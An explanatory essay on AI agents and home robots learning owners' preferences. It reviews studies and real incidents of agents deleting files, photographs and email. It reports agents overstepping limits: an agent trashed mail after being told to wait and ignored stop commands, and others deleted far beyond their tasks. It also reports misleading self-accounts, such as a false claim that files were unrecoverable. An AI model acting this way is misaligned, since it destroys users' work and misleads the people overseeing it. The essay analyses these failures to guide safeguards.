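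Four models then carried out tasks for these users, with and without a record of an earlier interaction. When the agents had the record and were told to infer preferences from it, they matched their users better, and their average rating rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. This was a gain of 18.5%, ranging from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent can therefore learn something about how often to ask from an earlier interaction, without asking the user directly. But the researchers assigned the preferences themselves, so *PrefIx* doesn't show whether, or how much, people really differ.

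A general setting may also be too broad. Someone who tells an assistant to stop asking for permission is probably thinking of calendar entries and shopping lists, and might still expect it to ask before deleting a folder of photographs. An agent that took the instruction literally would not ask even in cases like this, where asking matters most.

Agents also have trouble remembering such preferences over time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, tested this with four simulated users, each of whom had 99 sessions with an assistant over four months. The researchers based the users on characters from two television comedies and removed the names so that the models couldn't recognise them. Each user had separate preferences for work and personal life, five of which changed during the sessions. At the end, the assistant had to choose the right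 way to deal with the user in new situations.

| What the assistant had to go on | Right choices, average of four models |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search stored conversations or notes | About 50% |
| A text file of notes, which the assistant reads in full | 59.2% |

When told the user's preferences directly, the assistants chose correctly almost every time, so the failures came mainly from memory. Sometimes the information was stored but not retrieved. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. All the memory systems had stored the objection, but the three that rely on search did not retrieve it, and the assistant chose to keep contacting the user unprompted.

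The assistant with the text file had a different weakness. It applied its notes too widely. One user wanted to handle personal tasks one at a time but have related work tasks organised together, and the assistant handled the work tasks one at a time too. When a preference differed between work and personal life, the assistant with the file got both versions right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for an assistant with no memory.

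This test covered how users want to be consulted, not whether an assistant remembers facts about their belongings. But the same kind of failure could lead a robot to throw out an owner's tin. Suppose the owner explains in March why the tin should stay, and in June tells the robot to clear the worktop. A search for past conversations about clearing worktops may not find a remark about a grandmother. The robot might then ask again, which is only annoying, or treat the tin as rubbish.

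EgoAsk avoids part of this problem by storing each answer under the object it concerns, so a robot that recognises the tin can look up the answers stored for it. The owner still needs to know that the robot stored the right thing. One participant complained that the robot said "Okay, I've remembered it" without saying what it had remembered. If the robot repeated the instruction, for example by saying it would leave this tin where it is, the owner could correct a misunderstanding before the robot next cleaned.

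## Incidents: what has gone wrong in homes and on computers

In the experiments, nobody stood to lose anything they really cared about. Accident reports do describe real losses, and three questions help to sort them:

1. Did the agent know what its action would do?
2. Would almost anyone in the owner's place object to the result?
3. Did the objection depend on something only the owner knew?

For a serving dish that the robot knocks over without noticing, the answers are no, yes and no. For a dish it knows will fall, they are yes, yes and no. For the grandmother's tin, they are yes, no and yes.

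### Vacuum cleaners and wine glasses

Two well-known household accidents involved robot vacuums. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, a vacuum mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. Neither machine had a model of what people mind, but such a model would not have helped much, because a vacuum that can't tell hair from dust can't apply a rule about hair.

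*Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) summarises a talk by the historian Emily Kate Genatowski, who lived for a year with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with cameras, a laser scanner and its own language model. The robot detects obstacles, but it gestures and can be clumsy, and over the year it broke quite a few cups and vases and all of the wine glasses. When Genatowski tried to add it to the home insurance, the company thought the call was a joke.

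Almost anyone would object to losing all their wine glasses. The robot probably didn't predict that its arm would hit them, so this looks like clumsiness again. One of the vases may have been a keepsake, which would make the loss worse, but the robot had reason not to break it either way. A robot that reliably avoids breaking things will also protect most of the breakable things its owner treasures.

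The more personal preferences in this account were about whether people wanted the robot around. Some friends wanted it at their parties, while others didn't want it anywhere near them. Genatowski also learned not to take it near schools, churches or homes with small children. The owner noticed these preferences and decided where the robot went.

### How much home robots decide for themselves

None of these robots threw out anything like the tin. That is weak evidence that robots handle keepsakes well, because a vacuum doesn't sort clutter and humanoids are only starting to do housework. Vargas's *Home robots can already walk* reported in July 2026 that NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, had touch sensors and force control in its hands but still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Better hands will prevent some broken glassware, but they won't stop a robot from throwing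 out something like the tin.

A remote operator can make up for some of the robot's missing autonomy. When 1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. The operator already knows that people don't want their dishes broken, though they may still break a few while steering an arm by video. But they know no more about the owner's grandmother than the robot does, and would probably throw the tin away unless they thought to ask. Remote control therefore helps with preferences that nearly everyone shares, but personal ones remain as hard to learn as before. It also complicates accident reports, since we would learn nothing about the robot's own judgement from a case where an operator threw out the tin.

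### Four deletions and their causes

Software agents already delete things without supervision, and people have reported many more accidents with them. Four cases from the second half of 2026 all involved Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

In August, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent was working in a Unix-style shell on Windows, which writes the location of the user's files as /c/Users/ instead of C:\Users\. The agent apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place, so it deleted everything in the user's profile folder. It then apologised for a "typo".

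Later that month, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes, including a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Guillemot was tired of agents leaving junk in a temporary folder and asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and clear it afterwards. Fable suggested checking for agents that were still running, but Guillemot found the resulting code too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for dangers in the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which ran the safety test and deleted Guillemot's data. The article attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which presumably means that one name in the script came to refer to two locations.

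The largest deletion of files happened in September. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair a copy of some software for analysing stock options and leave the original alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions to the live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them by mistake. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. The agent also destroyed the file contents stored in Git, which records earlier versions of files, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

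The cause of the fourth case is not established. In November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the agent deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus while he was away. Cross writes that it is not public which model was used or how it reached the files. The agent could have misread the request, its file tools could have had a bug, or it could have had access to more than Baude intended.

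In the three cases with a reported cause, the agent was wrong about what it was deleting. In one it mistook the user's profile for a backup, in another it confused two locations in a script, and in the third it mistook pointers for folders. In the September case, its instructions said not to touch the originals, so it can't have lacked that preference.

Several smaller reports fit the same pattern. Paths in commands often need quotation marks, and a misplaced mark can make a command apply to a whole drive. Gizmochina (2026) reports that a script from OpenAI's Codex, meant to remove one type of temporary folder, emptied a drive because of one misplaced character. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a user of the code editor Cursor posted the agent's explanation that broken quoting had made its cleanup command miss its target. The CyberSec Guru also blames a quoting error, made while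 Claude Code was clearing a cache, for data loss at a project to preserve Bengaluru's historic inscriptions.

### Knowing that people mind, and failing to check

What the agents wrote afterwards is further evidence that they knew, without being told, that people share a dislike of losing their work. In the September case, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. Baude came back from lunch to find a message listing the lost files.

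A robot that had thrown out the tin would send no such message, because it would count the loss as part of the job.

However, not knowing what an action will do isn't always a separate problem from giving too little weight to a preference. Someone who cares about another person's files looks inside a folder before deleting it. In February 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it, on a folder it believed was empty. The command "rmdir" would have been safer, because it removes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise stops with an error.

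The expected-loss rule leads to the same conclusion. An empty folder does little harm, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a folder holds something valuable is a good reason to check it first. The model would presumably have given the same answer if asked, as models are better at recognising a hazard in a question than at avoiding one during a task.

Some precautions work regardless of what an agent knows about people. Cross recommends giving an agent write access only to the files its task requires, and keeping backups where it can't reach them. Baude's syllabus was saved because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. Limited access would probably have prevented the damage, since the job concerned a different file.

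These precautions protect keepsakes less well. To tidy a folder, an agent needs access to everything in it, including anything it might mistake for rubbish. A backup helps only if the owner notices the loss before the backup expires. People notice a missing drive within minutes but may not look for an old letter for years.

### Looking for a lost keepsake

The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and the agent erased a folder that it took to be empty but that held family photographs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the request included deleting temporary Office files. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reports that the agent erased 15 years of her pictures, including those of the couple's children, friends' weddings and travel. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number at more than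 15,000. The pictures weren't in the computer's trash, but Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore them from an earlier backup.

These photographs were at least as precious as the tin, and no shop could have replaced them, but the answers are still no, yes and no. The agent didn't know the folder had anything in it, and anyone could guess that a family wants to keep a folder called "photos". So a loss can be deeply personal even when the preference it violates is near-universal.

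The case also shows that asking the user may not be enough. Davidov gave the order, but the photographs were his wife's, so he might not have known which of the older files mattered if the agent had asked him. A household robot will often take orders from one person about things that belong to another.

An incident with an email inbox was closer to the keepsake type. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told (Yue's account, reproduced in Willison 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and Yue's instruction to wait was lost. The agent then began trashing every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue told it to stop several times by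 phone and finally had to run to the computer.

OpenClaw knew it was trashing mail, so the answer to the first question is yes. Nearly everyone would object to an agent clearing out their inbox without permission. But which old messages were worth keeping depended on Yue, so it made sense to have the agent wait and check Yue's preferences first, but the agent lost that instruction. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes similar memory failures, in which assistants had stored a preference but didn't apply it.

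Other cases involve instructions with words like "obsolete" and "junk", which leave the agent to decide what its owner has no use for. In *Cursor deleted files across my entire system*, a user describes asking the agent to remove obsolete files unrelated to the current project. It deleted documents, videos, design projects and programs, leaving the computer almost like a fresh installation of Windows. The agent may have treated everything unrelated to the project as obsolete. If so, it knew what it was deleting but was wrong about what the owner still wanted, as the robot was with the tin. But a faulty command could also have caused the loss, and most people would object to losing so much.

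One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had told Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. Codex went far beyond the folder and erased 700 gigabytes, years of the user's history. Another user had asked it to clean up "junk" and lost one small folder outside the project. That user listed the phrases in the request that might have caused the mistake. The second case is the closest match to the tin in size and in the wording of the request, though the user seemed relieved to have lost so little.

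| Incident | Did the agent know the effect? | Would almost anyone object? | Did it depend on what only the owner knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum smears animal waste | No | Yes | No |
| Vacuum catches a sleeper's hair | No | Yes | No |
| Humanoid breaks the wine glasses | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Profile folder taken for a backup | No | Yes | No |
| 700 gigabytes lost in a safety test | No | Yes | No |
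| 48,000 files behind junctions | No | Yes | No |
| Law professor's notes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Family photographs | No | Yes | No |
| Inbox cleared without permission | Yes | Yes | Partly: which messages mattered |
| "Obsolete" files | Unclear | Yes | Partly: what was obsolete |
| One folder lost in a "junk" cleanup | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the eleven incidents has clear answers of yes, no and yes. In most of them, the agent misjudged what its action would do and so violated a preference that nearly everyone shares. Better knowledge of people's preferences would not have corrected that misjudgment.

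Tidying tools can also make mistakes about a user's idiosyncratic preferences. Anthropic's guide to organising a desktop with Cowork requires the user to grant access to the files, but lists rules about what to keep, archive or delete as optional. In its example, Claude sorts more than 180 items into five folders. A user who skips the rules relies on the model's prior assumptions, which is reasonable for moving files but much riskier for deleting them.

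### Which losses people report

The table can't show how common each kind of mistake is, because people choose which accidents to report, and they are more likely to report dramatic ones, such as losing 48,000 files in under two minutes. The user who lost one small folder mentioned it in a thread about much bigger losses, and might never have posted otherwise. Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote in 2021 that milder side effects happen more often than catastrophic ones but get overlooked. They set up a public repository where researchers can report new cases.

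An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that in one year agents wipe 1,000 drives and delete 100,000 single items that mattered only to their owners. If one in five wiped drives leads to a public post, but only one in 10,000 lost items does, readers will see 200 reports of wiped drives and 10 of lost items. Wiped drives will seem 20 times as common as lost items, even though lost items are 100 times as common.

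Some owners of lost keepsakes can't report the loss because they haven't noticed it yet, and an agent that mistook the keepsake for rubbish won't tell them. The most complete reports therefore come from cases where both the agent and the owner could tell immediately that something terrible had happened.

The accounts also rest on few original sources. The stories of the profile folder and the 48,000 files each come from a single post on Reddit, a discussion site, and the post about the 48,000 files has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both cite a TechRadar article, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), so their agreement about the cause is not independent confirmation.

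Much of the evidence about causes comes from the agents' own explanations, which are partly reconstructions and can be wrong. According to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły"* (2026), Claude told Baude that nobody could restore the deleted files, but Dropbox restored them. In Saw_Moe's *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google forum, the agent wrote that a command had gone "rogue" and deleted a week's work, which explains very little. Google's reply apologised and promised an investigation but gave no cause.

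These reports also don't come from a cross-section of users. Most are from programmers, who give agents wide access to their computers and know where to post when something breaks. Many of the cases involve Claude, which may be because many of these programmers use it rather than because it is especially dangerous. None of the reports counts the folders that agents tidied without trouble. Even the September developer's record of one disaster in eleven jobs is not a failure rate, since it would not have made the news without the disaster.

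Incident databases make cases easier to find, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates. The AI Incident Database groups similar accidents with the same causes and system under the first one reported, so a second family that lost its photographs in the same way would not add to the incident count. Summaries can also omit details needed to classify a case. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the agent as ignoring Yue's commands. That fits the messages telling it to stop, but leaves out how the agent lost the original instruction.

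Developers can find accidents that no user has posted about. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents, mostly involving government websites. In one, Claude sent police a false tip about an unsolved killing. To turn a list like this into a rate, a developer would also have to publish how many comparable tasks its agents carried out.

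Even that would miss losses that neither the agent nor the owner had recognised. To find those, a developer could have its agents set files aside instead of deleting them, and a month later show consenting users a random sample of those files. The users would say which ones they wanted back and how much they would have minded losing them. With a few thousand answers, the developer could estimate how often an agent mistakes something treasured for rubbish. The example of the thousand homes used an invented figure for this rate.
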